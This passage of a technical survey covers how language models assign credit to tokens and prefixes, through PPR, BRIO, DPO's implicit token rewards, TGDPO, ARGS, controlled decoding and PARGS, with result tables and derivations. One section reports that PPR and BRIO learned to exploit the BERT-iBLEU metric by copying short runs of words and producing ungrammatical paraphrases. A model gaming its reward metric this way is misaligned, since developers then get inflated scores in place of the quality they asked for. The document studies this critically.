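Models trained by teacher forcing often produce worse outputs when the beam search is widened, which suggests that their probabilities don't reliably track quality. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019) found that a translation model gave its highest score to an empty translation for 51.8% of sentences. Ordinary beam search usually misses this output, but wider beams lower the BLEU score because the translations become too short. When Liu and colleagues widened the search from 4 beams to 100 in summarization, BART's ROUGE-1 score fell from 44.29 to 42.79, while BRIO's rose from 47.78 to 48.23.

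Lee and colleagues turned this into two tests. Beam monotonicity requires that the score not fall as the beam widens. Beam resilience requires that the score stay high as the beam narrows, down to greedy decoding with a single beam. Resilience is the more relevant test for token scores because greedy decoding depends entirely on how the model ranks the next token, whereas a wide search can explore several continuations before settling on a token.

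The tests are informative only alongside the scores, because neither test measures quality by itself. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one output per prompt will pass both, however bad the output is, because every search returns the same text.

### Results on paraphrasing

The main experiments trained two small pretrained models, T5-small (60 million parameters) and BART-base (139 million), to paraphrase Quora questions and image captions from the MSCOCO dataset. BERT-iBLEU was both the utility and the main test measure. It rewards a paraphrase for keeping the meaning of the input and penalises it for copying the wording. These are the averages over three runs for T5 on Quora. The last column gives the oracle score, which is the best among the 16 beam search outputs.

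| Training | Random sampling | Greedy decoding | 16 beams | Best of the 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher forcing | 71.81 | 52.16 | 45.57 | 88.60 |
| Minimum risk training | 72.20 | 67.57 | 65.06 | 81.71 |
| BRIO | 80.88 | 84.84 | 95.27 | 96.51 |
| PPR | 92.14 | 95.31 | 95.64 | 97.00 |

With 16 beams, PPR and BRIO are nearly tied. The other three combinations of model and dataset show the same pattern, with PPR ahead of BRIO by 0.2 to 1.4 points at 16 beams and by 14 to 15 points under greedy decoding. So the main benefit of PPR is that greedy decoding, which takes far less compute, does about as well as a wide search, as one would expect from training the choice between siblings directly.

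With teacher forcing, the best of the model's 16 outputs scored 88.60 on average (last column), but the output it ranked first scored 45.57. The model could already write good paraphrases by this measure, but it tended to rank copies of the question first, and copies score zero.

To see where the greedy advantage comes from, Lee and colleagues took 10-token outputs that beam search had ranked first and checked how highly the model ranked each token at the step where it was chosen. PPR models ranked these tokens at or near the top throughout. The baselines often ranked them lower in the early and middle steps and higher later, as BRIO does with A1 in the example above. Lee and colleagues take this as strong evidence that PPR models accurately estimate the value of partial sequences. The result more clearly shows that greedy decoding and beam search now agree, which would also happen if a model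 gave high scores to the wrong tokens with confidence.

An ablation with T5 and 16 beams, from single runs, separates the parts of the loss.

| Loss terms | Quora | MSCOCO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | 45.57 | 71.22 |
| Pseudo-reference | 77.41 | 91.24 |
| Reference and pseudo-reference | 43.48 | 70.37 |
| Ranking | 82.48 | 96.21 |
| Ranking and reference | 94.50 | 95.44 |
| Ranking and pseudo-reference | 95.50 | 96.42 |
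| All three | 95.64 | 96.10 |

Imitating the model's own best output gives a large improvement, even without comparing tokens. Adding the ranking loss improves results further, and unlike BRIO's ranking loss, it can train a working generator by itself. On MSCOCO, the model trained only to rank scored 96.02 with greedy decoding. The human references add almost nothing and slightly hurt results on MSCOCO, so nearly all of the training signal comes from the utility function.

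The ablation doesn't compare different rules for scoring a prefix. Averaging the scores of the outputs that continue from each token might have worked as well as taking the maximum, or better.

### A metric used for both training and testing

Training on the test metric makes high scores hard to interpret. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) deliberately trains on translation metrics, using minimum risk training, to analyse their faults. The PPR results deserve some suspicion for the same reason. The 60-million-parameter model scores well above the human-written paraphrases, which get 79.28 on Quora and 73.61 on MSCOCO, but it probably does not paraphrase much better than humans do.

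Niu, Yavuz and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Paraphrasing with Pretrained Language Models*, introduced the measure as a weighted harmonic mean:

$$\text{BERT-iBLEU} = \left( \frac{4 \cdot B^{-1} + (1 - C)^{-1}}{5} \right)^{-1}.$$

Here $B$ is the similarity in meaning between the input and the paraphrase, as judged by a language model, and $C$ is the BLEU overlap between them. A paraphrase with a similarity of 0.95 scores 88.7 (on a scale of 0 to 100) if the overlap is 0.3, and 96.0 if the overlap is zero. Plain BLEU is zero when the two texts share no run of four words. A model can therefore avoid the penalty while keeping most of the input, by changing occasional words so that no run of four remains.

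Lee and colleagues state in their appendix that both PPR and BRIO learned to exploit this loophole by copying runs of up to three words. Given a caption about an office cubicle with four different types of computers, PPR produced the ungrammatical sentence "An office cubicle containing 4 different types computers." The measure has no term for grammar.

Part of the gap between the models and the humans may come from the data rather than from models exploiting the measure. Niu and colleagues point out that Quora's pairs are duplicate questions and not necessarily paraphrases. One pair matches a 27-year-old asking whether it is too late for medical school with someone asking how old is too old to start, and a reference like that deserves a low score. Niu and colleagues also found that the measure agreed with human judges on 68.9% of comparisons, against 45.3% for BLEU. But those comparisons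 involved systems that had not trained on the measure by reinforcement learning or ranking, and agreement could be much lower for outputs that exploit it.

Lee and colleagues addressed the fluency problem with a second utility, which lowers the score when the paraphrase is much less predictable to a language model than the input. In single runs with T5 on MSCOCO, PPR again led BRIO under greedy decoding, 87.79 to 81.11, but BRIO was slightly ahead with 16 beams, 88.84 to 88.57. In the published examples, BRIO turns a small television into a large one and yellow fruits into orange ones. PPR keeps the fruits yellow and omits the television's size, but adds nothing false. Comparing sibling tokens should catch wrong words like "large" or "orange", though a handful of examples can't establish how often this happens.

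Human judges also compared outputs, all produced with 16 beams. PPR won 24% of its comparisons with BRIO and lost 18%, and it won 58% against teacher forcing and lost 12%. The result against teacher forcing is convincing, but the result against BRIO is weak, because with this many ties it would take roughly 450 comparisons to clearly distinguish a six-point gap from chance. The judges did not compare greedy outputs, where PPR has its large lead in the automatic scores, so it is unknown whether people would notice that lead.

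Translation from English to Romanian is a better test because its utility depends on human references that are harder to game. Each translation had to include one to three given words, and the utility was the BLEU score multiplied by the share of these words that appeared. Training started from an existing translation model and used just under 100,000 sentence pairs.

| Training | BLEU, 16 beams | Required words included, 16 beams | Utility, greedy | Utility, 16 beams |
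| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher forcing | 27.79 | 84.99% | 23.97 | 24.87 |
| BRIO | 27.21 | 92.33% | 24.81 | 25.59 |
| PPR | 28.46 | 93.23% | 26.36 | 27.14 |

The gains are much smaller than in paraphrasing and come from single runs, but they are more believable. BRIO included more of the required words but lowered BLEU somewhat, while PPR improved both. PPR's greedy translations also had higher utility than BRIO's translations at any beam width.

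### When pairwise losses help

These experiments don't test the premise that ranking siblings is easier than scoring prefixes, because minimum risk training and BRIO both work on whole outputs. A direct test would add a model that uses the same prefix trees but learns to predict each prefix's score.

Theory offers some guidance. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, a different group, ask when it helps to learn from differences between rewards if the rewards themselves are available. They assume that the average reward for action $a$ in context $x$ has two parts,

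$$r(x, a) = f(x, a) + b(x),$$

where $b(x)$ is the same for every action. For text, the context could be a prefix and the action the next token, with $b$ reflecting how hard the prompt is. Pointwise regression fits each reward. Pairwise regression fits the differences between rewards in the same context, so $b$ cancels.

If the functions available to the model can represent $f$ but not $b$, the error bound for pointwise regression contains a term that more data doesn't remove. The bound for pairwise regression has no such term. *Pointwise or Pairwise* also constructs a case in which pointwise regression keeps choosing badly no matter how many contexts it learns from, while the chance that pairwise regression makes any mistake shrinks exponentially with the number of contexts. These results are the clearest argument for PPR, since the overall level at a prefix doesn't affect which next token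 is best and may be hard to learn.

For linear models, however, neither approach is always better. Pairwise regression discards the absolute level, which can be informative when the model is able to represent it. In a simulation, one feature of the action determined its value, and the data mostly contained one setting of that feature in each context. With no $b$ term, pointwise regression did better in every instance. As $b$ grew, pairwise regression overtook it. When the data never contained both settings in the same context, pairwise regression couldn't learn which was better, but pointwise regression still could, by comparing rewards across contexts.

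PPR has the same weakness because it learns nothing about tokens that the search didn't return. In an experiment on choosing among a language model's responses, *Pointwise or Pairwise* found that pairs had a clear advantage over pointwise regression under all three reward models only with at least 64 scored responses per prompt. With 512, the shortfall from the best available response was 9.7% to 24.0% smaller with pairs. PPR trained on at most 32 outputs per prompt, divided among all the branches of a tree. The settings differ too much to apply the 64-response threshold directly to PPR, but the results suggest that sparse branches may be a serious limitation.

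The theory also assumes that errors in the observed rewards average out to zero. PPR's scores don't satisfy this if the goal is to estimate the best output a token could lead to. The best sampled output can't be better than the best possible one, so any error is an underestimate, usually a larger one for tokens with few sampled outputs. Errors that differ between sibling tokens don't cancel when the tokens are compared. The theorems also cover squared differences rather than margin losses, so they support the general idea behind PPR more than the method itself.

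Later work has applied the idea to steps of reasoning instead of tokens. According to *Pointwise or Pairwise*, a 2025 system for mathematics called rStar-Math turns scores from a tree search into pairs of better and worse steps, and its developers found that this worked better than predicting the scores. A similar test in *Pointwise or Pairwise* was inconclusive. With one type of scorer, a model solved 16 of 100 competition problems when the scorer was trained pairwise and 15 when it was trained pointwise. With another type, it solved 13 and 10, respectively. The scores in that test reflected how often the attempts through a step succeeded, not the best attempt. Averaging in this way would put B ahead of A on the example tree, while methods that learn best-completion scores from human preferences choose A, as PPR does.

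## Token rewards whose total explains a preference

PPR can compare tokens only where several sampled outputs share a prefix and then diverge. Most collections of human preferences have just two responses per prompt, and these often diverge within a few words. The additive approach can use such data. It gives every token a reward, combines the rewards into a score for the whole text, and adjusts the rewards until preferred texts tend to score higher. It never compares prefixes, so it does not need to assume that texts keep their ranking when truncated.

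In the simplest version, a text's score is the sum of its token rewards, which are fitted with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, state the assumption that quality adds up over tokens and call it natural. With a plain sum, this assumption doesn't restrict how finished texts can be scored. Each token's reward can depend on the whole prefix, so the last token's reward could equal the entire score, with all the others zero.

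That freedom is also the main weakness. Suppose the preferred text has three tokens and the rejected text's rewards total 2. Token rewards of (0, 0, 3) and (1, 1, 1) both total 3, so either set gives the preferred text a 73% chance of winning. Potential-based shaping turns the first set into the second, with potentials of 0 at the prompt, 1 after the first token, 2 after the second and 0 at the end. More comparisons of finished texts would not help to choose between the two sets. But if a developer used the rewards to drop weak drafts after two tokens, this draft would score 0 under the first set and 2 under the second.

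### Four ways to combine token rewards

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, learned token rewards from rankings of a model's own outputs. The model writes $K$ texts for the same prompt, and an automatic measure ranks them. With $e_k$ for the combined score of the text in place $k$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\exp(e_k)}{\sum_{i \ge k} \exp(e_i)}.$$

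This treats the ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the texts, then the best of the rest, and so on. With two texts and summed token rewards, the loss is again the Bradley–Terry loss.

Their token rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a sum favours length. Twenty tokens at 0.3 add up to 6, while ten tokens at 0.5 add up to only 5. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried the average, a soft maximum and a soft minimum. They reasoned that one key word can make a good prompt, whereas a summary has to be good throughout. The soft maximum is

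$$e = C\, \tau \log \sum_t \exp(r_t / \tau),$$

where $C$ is the average length of the $K$ texts, and the soft minimum replaces $\tau$ with $-\tau$.

With $\tau = 2$, the value used in the experiments, the soft maximum and soft minimum behave little like a true maximum or minimum, and for texts of equal length both are close to the average. Suppose a five-token prompt has one token that scores 1 and four that score 0. Under a true maximum, it would tie with a prompt whose tokens all score 1. Under the soft maximum, it ties with a prompt whose tokens all score 0.24, compared with 0.20 under the average and 0.16 under the soft minimum.

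Text length also affects the soft maximum and soft minimum. Doubling the length raises the soft maximum by about 1.39 (before multiplying by $C$) and lowers the soft minimum by the same amount, while raising every token reward from 0 to 1 adds only 1. The soft minimum therefore can't rank a text above another half its length, however good the longer text's tokens are. It strongly favors short texts, although Yang and colleagues consider it suitable for summaries on the grounds that length does not confound it.

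The limit of 1 per token rules out (0, 0, 3) in favor of (1, 1, 1), because no token's reward can be 3. It also means that in a text of average length, one token's reward can change the averaged score by at most 1. If a missing "not" ruins an answer, the model therefore has to spread the penalty over the later tokens.

### Prompts and summaries

When there were no reference texts, Yang and colleagues raised the probability of each sampled token in proportion to its own reward, ignoring later rewards. Under this rule, (0, 0, 3) reinforces only the last token, while (1, 1, 1) reinforces all three. Ordinary reinforcement learning would credit the first token with the full total of 3 in both cases. When there were references, they kept teacher forcing but weighted each token by its share of the total reward, so (0, 0, 3) trains the model only on the last token and (1, 1, 1) weights all three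 equally. Both methods depend on how the total is divided among the tokens, which the rankings do not determine.

The first task was to write a five-token prompt that makes another model classify text correctly, given 16 labelled examples per class. The second was to summarise news with T5-small. Yang and colleagues ranked summaries by Meteor score and tested them with ROUGE, to avoid training on the test measure. In this table, the baseline for prompts is RLPrompt, a reinforcement learning method, scored by accuracy in percent. The baseline for summaries is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, scored by ROUGE-1.

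| Combination rule | SST-2 | Yelp | AG News | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 90.5 | 94.2 | 79.7 | 38.88 | 31.79 |
| Sum | 92.6 | 94.7 | 82.8 | 40.70 | 33.27 |
| Average | 92.6 | 94.7 | 82.8 | 40.94 | 33.62 |
| Soft minimum | 91.9 | 94.4 | 82.4 | 40.78 | 33.57 |
| Soft maximum | 91.2 | 94.8 | 83.3 | 39.98 | 32.50 |

Sum and average are the same rule for prompts of fixed length. Yang and colleagues take the soft maximum's lead on Yelp and AG News as support for the key-word idea, but the standard deviations there are 0.5 to 1.5 points, and the rules are almost identical. The differences between rules are more reliable for summaries, where no ROUGE-1 score has a standard deviation above 0.14. The gains are still modest in absolute terms. On CNN/DailyMail, copying the first three sentences of the article scores 40.10.

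When Yang and colleagues replaced the token rewards with one learned reward for the whole text, the advantage over the baselines mostly disappeared and training became less stable. This is good evidence that token rewards improved training, but weaker evidence that the right words received the rewards. Shuffling the learned weights among the tokens of each summary would test the second claim more directly.

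The language model's output changes during training, so the reward model has to score new kinds of text. Yang and colleagues therefore retrained the reward model periodically during the first half of training. This helped more with generating prompts, a task the original language model could barely do, than with summaries. Ranking three or more texts at a time generally worked better than ranking two.

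### Rewarding phrases

Tokens are often fragments such as "Brit" or "neo", whose contribution depends on what comes next. The usual reward model processes text from left to right, so it can't use later tokens to score earlier ones. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, therefore gave rewards to short segments. A new segment starts wherever the fine-tuned model is very uncertain about the next token, on the theory that the rest of a phrase is easy to predict once it has begun. They averaged the segment rewards to score each response and fitted these scores to human preferences with the Bradley–Terry loss.

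They then trained three models with PPO, dividing each segment's reward evenly among its tokens. Each pair of figures gives the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, then the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests.

| Unit of reward | Phi3-mini Instruct | Phi3.1-mini | Llama 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before PPO | 18.9 / 25.1 | 14.9 / 14.5 | 16.3 / 10.4 |
| Whole response | 27.1 / 31.3 | 19.4 / 19.5 | 21.2 / 18.7 |
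| Token | 27.8 / 27.2 | 22.5 / 23.2 | 23.8 / 26.0 |
| Segment | 31.1 / 34.0 | 26.2 / 28.5 | 25.1 / 30.4 |

Segments did best throughout, and tokens clearly beat whole responses on two of the three models. Yin and colleagues also tried sentences on Phi3-mini, splitting at commas and colons as well as full stops. Sentences scored 25.6 and 32.8, so using a larger unit did not reliably improve results either. Some of the segments' advantage comes from response length. On Llama, they led tokens by 7.7 points in the raw AlpacaEval win rate but by only 1.3 after correcting for length.

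The unit of reward may matter less than how the rewards are rescaled. PPO needs rewards on a standard scale, but segment rewards vary with their position in the response, so Yin and colleagues rescaled them using the estimated mean and spread at each position. Three simpler approaches, including no rescaling, reduced the length-corrected score on Phi3-mini from 31.1 to between 17.3 and 20.3. This loss is far larger than the gap between segments and tokens, so the comparison of units is fair only if the rescaling suited each unit equally well.

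A score for a whole response can't simply serve as a segment reward. In another experiment, Yin and colleagues applied the whole-response reward model at the end of each segment and trained on the results. The length-corrected score fell to 14.4, below that of the untrained model, and the average response shrank from 1,473 characters to 691. A probable reason is double counting. If a reward model gives three successive prefixes 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, they add up to 1.8, although the finished text is worth only 0.7. If the scores are negative, every extra segment lowers the total, so the model learns to stop early.

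Yin and colleagues show coloured examples of how their models assign credit within a response. The token model gave high rewards to parts of words such as "meditation" and to tokens in repeated sentences. The segment model gave consistently low rewards to the repetitions, as one would hope, but these examples are a very small sample.

### Dividing a fixed score among sentences

In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divide an existing reward model's score for a response first among its sentences and then among the tokens of each sentence, instead of fitting token rewards to preferences. They argue that people judge sentences or ideas, so dividing a noisy score directly among tokens amplifies the noise.

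To find a sentence's share, the method replaces the sentence with several variants and records how the score and the sentence's internal representation change. A regression on these changes gives an influence vector, which shows how the score responds to changes in meaning. A rule from bargaining theory then sets the shares. For sentences with unrelated influence vectors, the shares are proportional to the vectors' lengths, so lengths of 3 and 1 give shares of 75% and 25%. Within each sentence, a small network, trained together with the language model, assigns the tokens positive weights that sum to one.

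The shares always add up to the right total, but they measure how sensitive the score is to a sentence, not whether the sentence is good. They are also never negative. In practice, the method uses them to scale the training signal for the whole response, so training reinforces every token in a better-than-expected response, including those in a false sentence. It may reinforce the false sentence most if that sentence strongly affects the score.

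Chen and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B and had GPT-4o-mini compare the results. The full method won about 53% of comparisons with standard reinforcement learning and lost 36.5%. It won 54.5% and lost 35.4% against a sentence-only version, and won about 49% and lost 41.6% against a token-only version. By GPT-4o-mini's judgments, then, the token stage contributed more than the sentence stage. With a reward model as the judge, the sentence stage appeared to contribute more, since the full method led the sentence-only version by 5 points and the token-only version by 9. The case for the sentence stage rests more on stability, because Chen and colleagues found that token-only training was more likely to go wrong early on under aggressive settings.

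### The token rewards inside DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, but it also fits the additive pattern. The formula for the best policy under a drift penalty, rearranged for the reward, gives

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\beta} \log Z(x).$$

The second term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss. The first is a sum over tokens, because the probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities. DPO therefore learns token rewards of the form

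$$\hat r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}.$$

In DPO, a token has a positive reward if training made it more likely. In *From r to Q\**, Rafailov and colleagues show that at the optimum this reward equals $r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s)$, which is the underlying reward plus a shaping term that uses the value function as its potential. They also prove that every token reward has an equivalent in this form, so DPO does not restrict which preferences a model can express.

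At any prefix where the two models differ, tokens drawn from the reference model have a negative average reward, equal to minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence divided by $\beta$, so zero is not a neutral reward. Rafailov and colleagues use this to explain why DPO often makes even the preferred responses less likely. Totals of −1 and −3 fit a preference exactly as well as 1 and −1, because only the difference between them matters.

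They tested credit assignment on a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer. The correct summary gives the offer as 38k for an entry-level position. When they changed this to 250k for a management position, the rewards for the changed tokens stood out, while those for most other tokens stayed similar. They call this evidence qualitative and say larger studies are needed. As with the arithmetic example in *Beyond Imitation*, the model's input already contained the correct facts, so the test mainly required detecting a mismatch between the summary and the post.

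On 256 prompts, beam search with five beams raised the DPO models' win rates by 10 to 15 percentage points, which suggests that the models' token probabilities are of some use in choosing between partial texts. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rates fell. These results don't establish whether the token rewards already identify the better response halfway through.

### How training settles on one division

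Preferences do not determine how the total is divided among the tokens, so the division depends on the model and the training procedure. Regularisation, for example, favours small rewards. In the example tree, among the token rewards that reproduce the judge's utilities, those with the smallest sum of squares give each first token a third of the sum of the utilities below it, which is 0.33 for A and 0.37 for B.

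DPO instead requires the trained model's probabilities to add up to one at every prefix. If preferences cover all four outputs, this constraint determines every token reward. The table assumes that the reference model is equally likely to start with A or B.

| Method | A | A, then 1 | A, then 2 | B | B, then 1 | B, then 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward only at the end | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
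| Smallest sum of squares | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| DPO, $\beta = 1$ | −0.14 | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.12 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| DPO, $\beta = 10$ | 0.06 | 0.16 | −0.84 | −0.21 | 0.04 | −0.06 |

All four rows predict the same preferences, because DPO lowers all the totals by the same amount. In the second row, B has the higher first reward, although A can still lead to the best total. The prompt-writing update of Yang and colleagues uses only a token's own reward, so it would choose B.

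DPO's rewards already include the value of what follows, so one can compare A and B directly, and which is better depends on $\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, the trained model stays close to the reference model and still follows A with the bad ending about 60% of the time, so B is the better start. At $\beta = 10$, it almost always follows A with the good ending, so A is better. Real preference data usually contain one pair per prompt, which leaves much more undetermined than in this example.

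Shared parameters narrow the choice of token rewards further. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) learns token rewards from preferences before training with PPO, and its theory assumes that each reward is a weighted sum of known features. Only the weights are then unknown, and varied comparisons can determine them as far as they affect preferences. But a unique answer can still be wrong. If tokens 1 and 2 in the example tree each had to earn the same reward after A as after B, the least-squares fit to the utilities would give B a reward 0.05 higher than A's and rank B1 above A1, even though A1 is the best output.

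Neural networks share parameters less rigidly, and this sharing is probably how training on totals produces useful token-level credit. If the same kind of error appears in many rejected texts, surrounded by different words, giving the error a low reward is the simplest way to explain all the preferences. The same process can also reward a feature that merely accompanies good answers, such as a cheerful opening. It is also not guaranteed to work for any particular prefix, because training only on finished texts can leave the scores of unfinished ones arbitrary.

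### Training on DPO's token rewards

If DPO's token rewards identify the words that matter, a second round of training should be able to use them. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, first train a model with DPO and compute its token rewards $\hat r$. They then train with a weighted version of the DPO loss,

$$L = -\log \sigma\Big(\sum_t (1 + \alpha \hat r^w_t)\, \ell^w_t - \sum_t (1 - \alpha \hat r^l_t)\, \ell^l_t\Big),$$

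where $w$ and $l$ mark the preferred and rejected responses and $\ell_t$ is the scaled log-ratio of the model now in training. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a token with a reward of 0.4 gets a weight of 1.2 in a preferred response and 0.8 in a rejected one. Setting $\alpha$ to zero gives back DPO.

If a bad token in a preferred response has a reward of −0.4, it still gets a positive weight of 0.8, so the loss pushes its probability up, only less strongly. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the loss lowers the probability of such tokens, but it doesn't do so directly. Their derivation also drops a term on the grounds that it doesn't depend on the model in training. This leaves the best solution for a single pair unchanged, but it can change the best compromise across many pairs.

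TGDPO still had a higher win rate than DPO in 11 of 12 comparisons across four combinations of model and preference data, by 1.7 to 7.5 points. The largest gain and the only loss, of 1.3 points, were both on MT-Bench, which has 80 test cases, so they correspond to about six test cases and one test case, respectively. The gains on Arena-Hard, from 2.2 to 4.3 points, are more convincing because they appear in all four settings. TGDPO was also much more robust to long training. When Zhu and colleagues trained until the loss levelled off, DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 41.7% to 30.7%, while TGDPO's was 43.9%.

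It is less clear that accurate credit produced these gains. Zhu and colleagues tested TGDPO with token rewards from two DPO models, whose own win rates were 34.8% and 41.7%. TGDPO's win rate was 42.8% with the weaker model's rewards and 43.9% with the stronger model's, and it scored 34.3% on Arena-Hard with either. They present this as robustness, but it could also mean that the exact rewards hardly matter and that uneven weights help for some other reason, such as preventing the damage from long training. Random weights of the same size would be a useful control.

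In *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, Chen, Wang and Yan (2026) use the same kind of log-ratio for mathematical reasoning. They train a copy of a model so hard on a fixed batch of the original's solutions that the copy drifts far from the original. The log-ratio between the two then serves as a token reward for training the original, with a limit on how far it may drift. The resulting model performs at least as well as the copy, with much less drift. With other ways of constructing the rewards, even copies that had become worse than the original provided a useful signal. Comparing two models can therefore provide more useful information than either model's output suggests, but better performance after training does not show that each token's reward was right.

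## Giving unfinished text the label of the finished response

Token rewards that add up to a preference are mostly useful for training. A developer who lacks the resources to retrain a model can instead steer it during generation, but this requires a score for every prefix. One option is to score prefixes with a reward model trained on finished responses. Another is to truncate the responses and give each prefix the label of the response it came from. This way of making training data relies on truncated responses keeping the same ranking as the full ones.

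### Steering a frozen model

In reward-guided decoding, the language model itself does not change. At each step it proposes a few likely next tokens, and a separate reward model scores the prefix that each would produce. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, add the two numbers together:

$$\text{score}(a) = f(s,a) + w\, r(s'),$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the language model's logit for token $a$, $r(s')$ is the reward model's score for the longer prefix, and $w$ is a weight. Suppose two tokens have logits of 2.0 and 1.5 and rewards of 0.2 and 0.8. With $w = 1.5$ their scores are 2.3 and 2.7, so the less likely token wins. The greedy version of ARGS picks the highest score among the $k$ most likely tokens, and another version samples from them. At a temperature of 1, sampling gives each candidate a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s) \exp(w\, r(s'))$. This is the exact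 steering formula from the first section, except that it has the reward model's score for an unfinished text where the formula needs that text's value.

Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS with LLaMA-7B on HH-RLHF, a dataset of paired replies that crowd workers had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. With ten candidates per step, the greedy version raised the average reward from 5.73 to 6.87. Some increase is unsurprising because the same reward model guided the decoding and scored the results. GPT-4 rated ARGS at least as good as greedy decoding on 64.33% of 300 prompts, and at least as good as top-k sampling (random choice among the most likely tokens) on 54.33%. These figures include ties, so ARGS lost 45.67% of its comparisons with top-k sampling and won more than it lost only if fewer than 9% were ties.

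The average reward rose with the weight $w$ up to a point and then fell. Khanov and colleagues suggest that a high weight favours short-term reward. If the prefix score were the best final reward still reachable from that prefix, the highest weight would give the best result, so the decline is a sign that the scores measure something else.

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train a prefix scorer to predict the average final reward if the reference model continues from the prefix, which is 0.2 for A and 0.55 for B in the example tree. They sample responses from the reference model, score each finished response, and fit the score of every prefix to that final reward by squared error. Since one prefix can lead to many endings, the best fit is the average. A variant called CD-Q fits each prefix's score to the average score one token later, so it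 can also learn from text that the reference model did not write. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, use a similar squared loss on text with human labels, such as comments rated for toxicity, and give longer prefixes more weight.

Controlled decoding learns from complete samples of the reference model's output, while ARGS uses that model only to propose candidates for the next token. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) draws this contrast when it adapts both methods.

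The prefix scorer can choose single tokens or whole blocks. In the blockwise version, the model writes $K$ continuations of up to 32 tokens, keeps the one with the highest prefix score, and carries on from there. When the reward was the length of the response, choosing among 6 blocks at a time did about as well as best-of-50, which writes 50 complete responses and keeps the best. On helpful and harmless dialogue, choosing token by token hardly improved on the baselines. Blocks did much better, and longer blocks generally did best, but neither version of the scorer matched best-of-K. These results aren't enough to blame the idea of a prefix score, because the scorers were also inaccurate on finished text. They picked the preferred reply in a pair about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model they learned from. Still, two prefixes that differ in one token usually have nearly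 equal values, so a small error is enough to reverse their order.

### Why prefix scores can be arbitrary

ARGS uses a reward model trained only on finished replies. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), standard training applies the loss to the model's output at the last token and discards the outputs at all earlier tokens. Rashid and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that such a model may give an unfinished text any score.

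The proof needs only one construction. Take a reward model $r$ that minimises the Bradley–Terry loss on finished texts, and pick any number $v(s)$ for each unfinished prefix $s$. Then define

$$r'(s) = \begin{cases} r(s) & \text{if } s \text{ is finished,} \\ v(s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A finished text ends with a special token, so no text falls into both cases. The loss contains only the scores of finished texts, so $r'$ has the same loss as $r$ for every $v$. Rashid and colleagues reach the same conclusion by writing the score of a prefix as a sum of token rewards and observing that the finished texts give too few equations to determine those rewards.

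In the example tree, a reward model can score all four outputs perfectly while giving 7 to A and −3 to B, or the reverse.

The theorem covers what the loss permits, and a trained network may behave better than the theorem's worst case. The network uses the same weights for finished and unfinished text, and half of an accurate answer probably resembles a good answer more closely than half of a muddled one does. ARGS also compares prefixes that differ only in their last token, so any general penalty for being unfinished should mostly cancel out.

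Rashid and colleagues ran a small check with 40 pairs of human-written summaries, some complete and the rest cut to 25%, 50% or 75% of their length. Two people chose the more promising summary in each pair. An ordinary reward model agreed with them on 80% of the complete pairs, but on only 43% to 50% of the truncated ones, excluding ties. Agreement on the truncated pairs was close to chance, though there were only about ten pairs at each length. The people also had to guess how the fragments would end, so their guesses may account for some of the disagreement.

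Researchers still use ordinary reward models this way. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) scores partial replies with a DeBERTa model trained on general human preferences, and *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses ARGS as its token-level baseline.

### A label for every length

The remedy that Rashid and colleagues propose is to train the reward model on unfinished text too. They call the method PARGS, for Partial Alignment as Reward-Guided Sampling. It takes a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, cuts both after $i$ tokens, and treats the opening of the preferred response as the winner:

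$$L_i = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w^{1:i}) - r(x, y_l^{1:i})\big),$$

where $y^{1:i}$ means the first $i$ tokens of $y$. Two 50-token summaries give 50 training pairs, all with the same label. Training on every length would be expensive, so Rashid and colleagues use a random selection, 1.5 to 2 times the size of the original dataset.

Taken literally, this labelling rule is wrong for many pairs. If a rejected summary is excellent until a wrong figure in its last line, the rule still labels every partial text before that line as worse. If both responses start with the same words, the model always gives those identical openings equal scores, so comparing them provides no training signal.

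To write text, PARGS samples each token from the ten most likely candidates, with probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\big(\beta\, r(s')\big).$$

Apart from the retrained reward model, this is the sampling version of ARGS.

### From crude labels to win probabilities

Wrong labels do less damage than one might expect, because the same two openings can appear in many pairs with different endings and different winners. Suppose that texts starting with $p$ beat texts starting with $q$ in a share $c$ of these pairs. With $d = r(p) - r(q)$ for the score gap, the average loss is

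$$-c \log \sigma(d) - (1-c) \log\big(1 - \sigma(d)\big).$$

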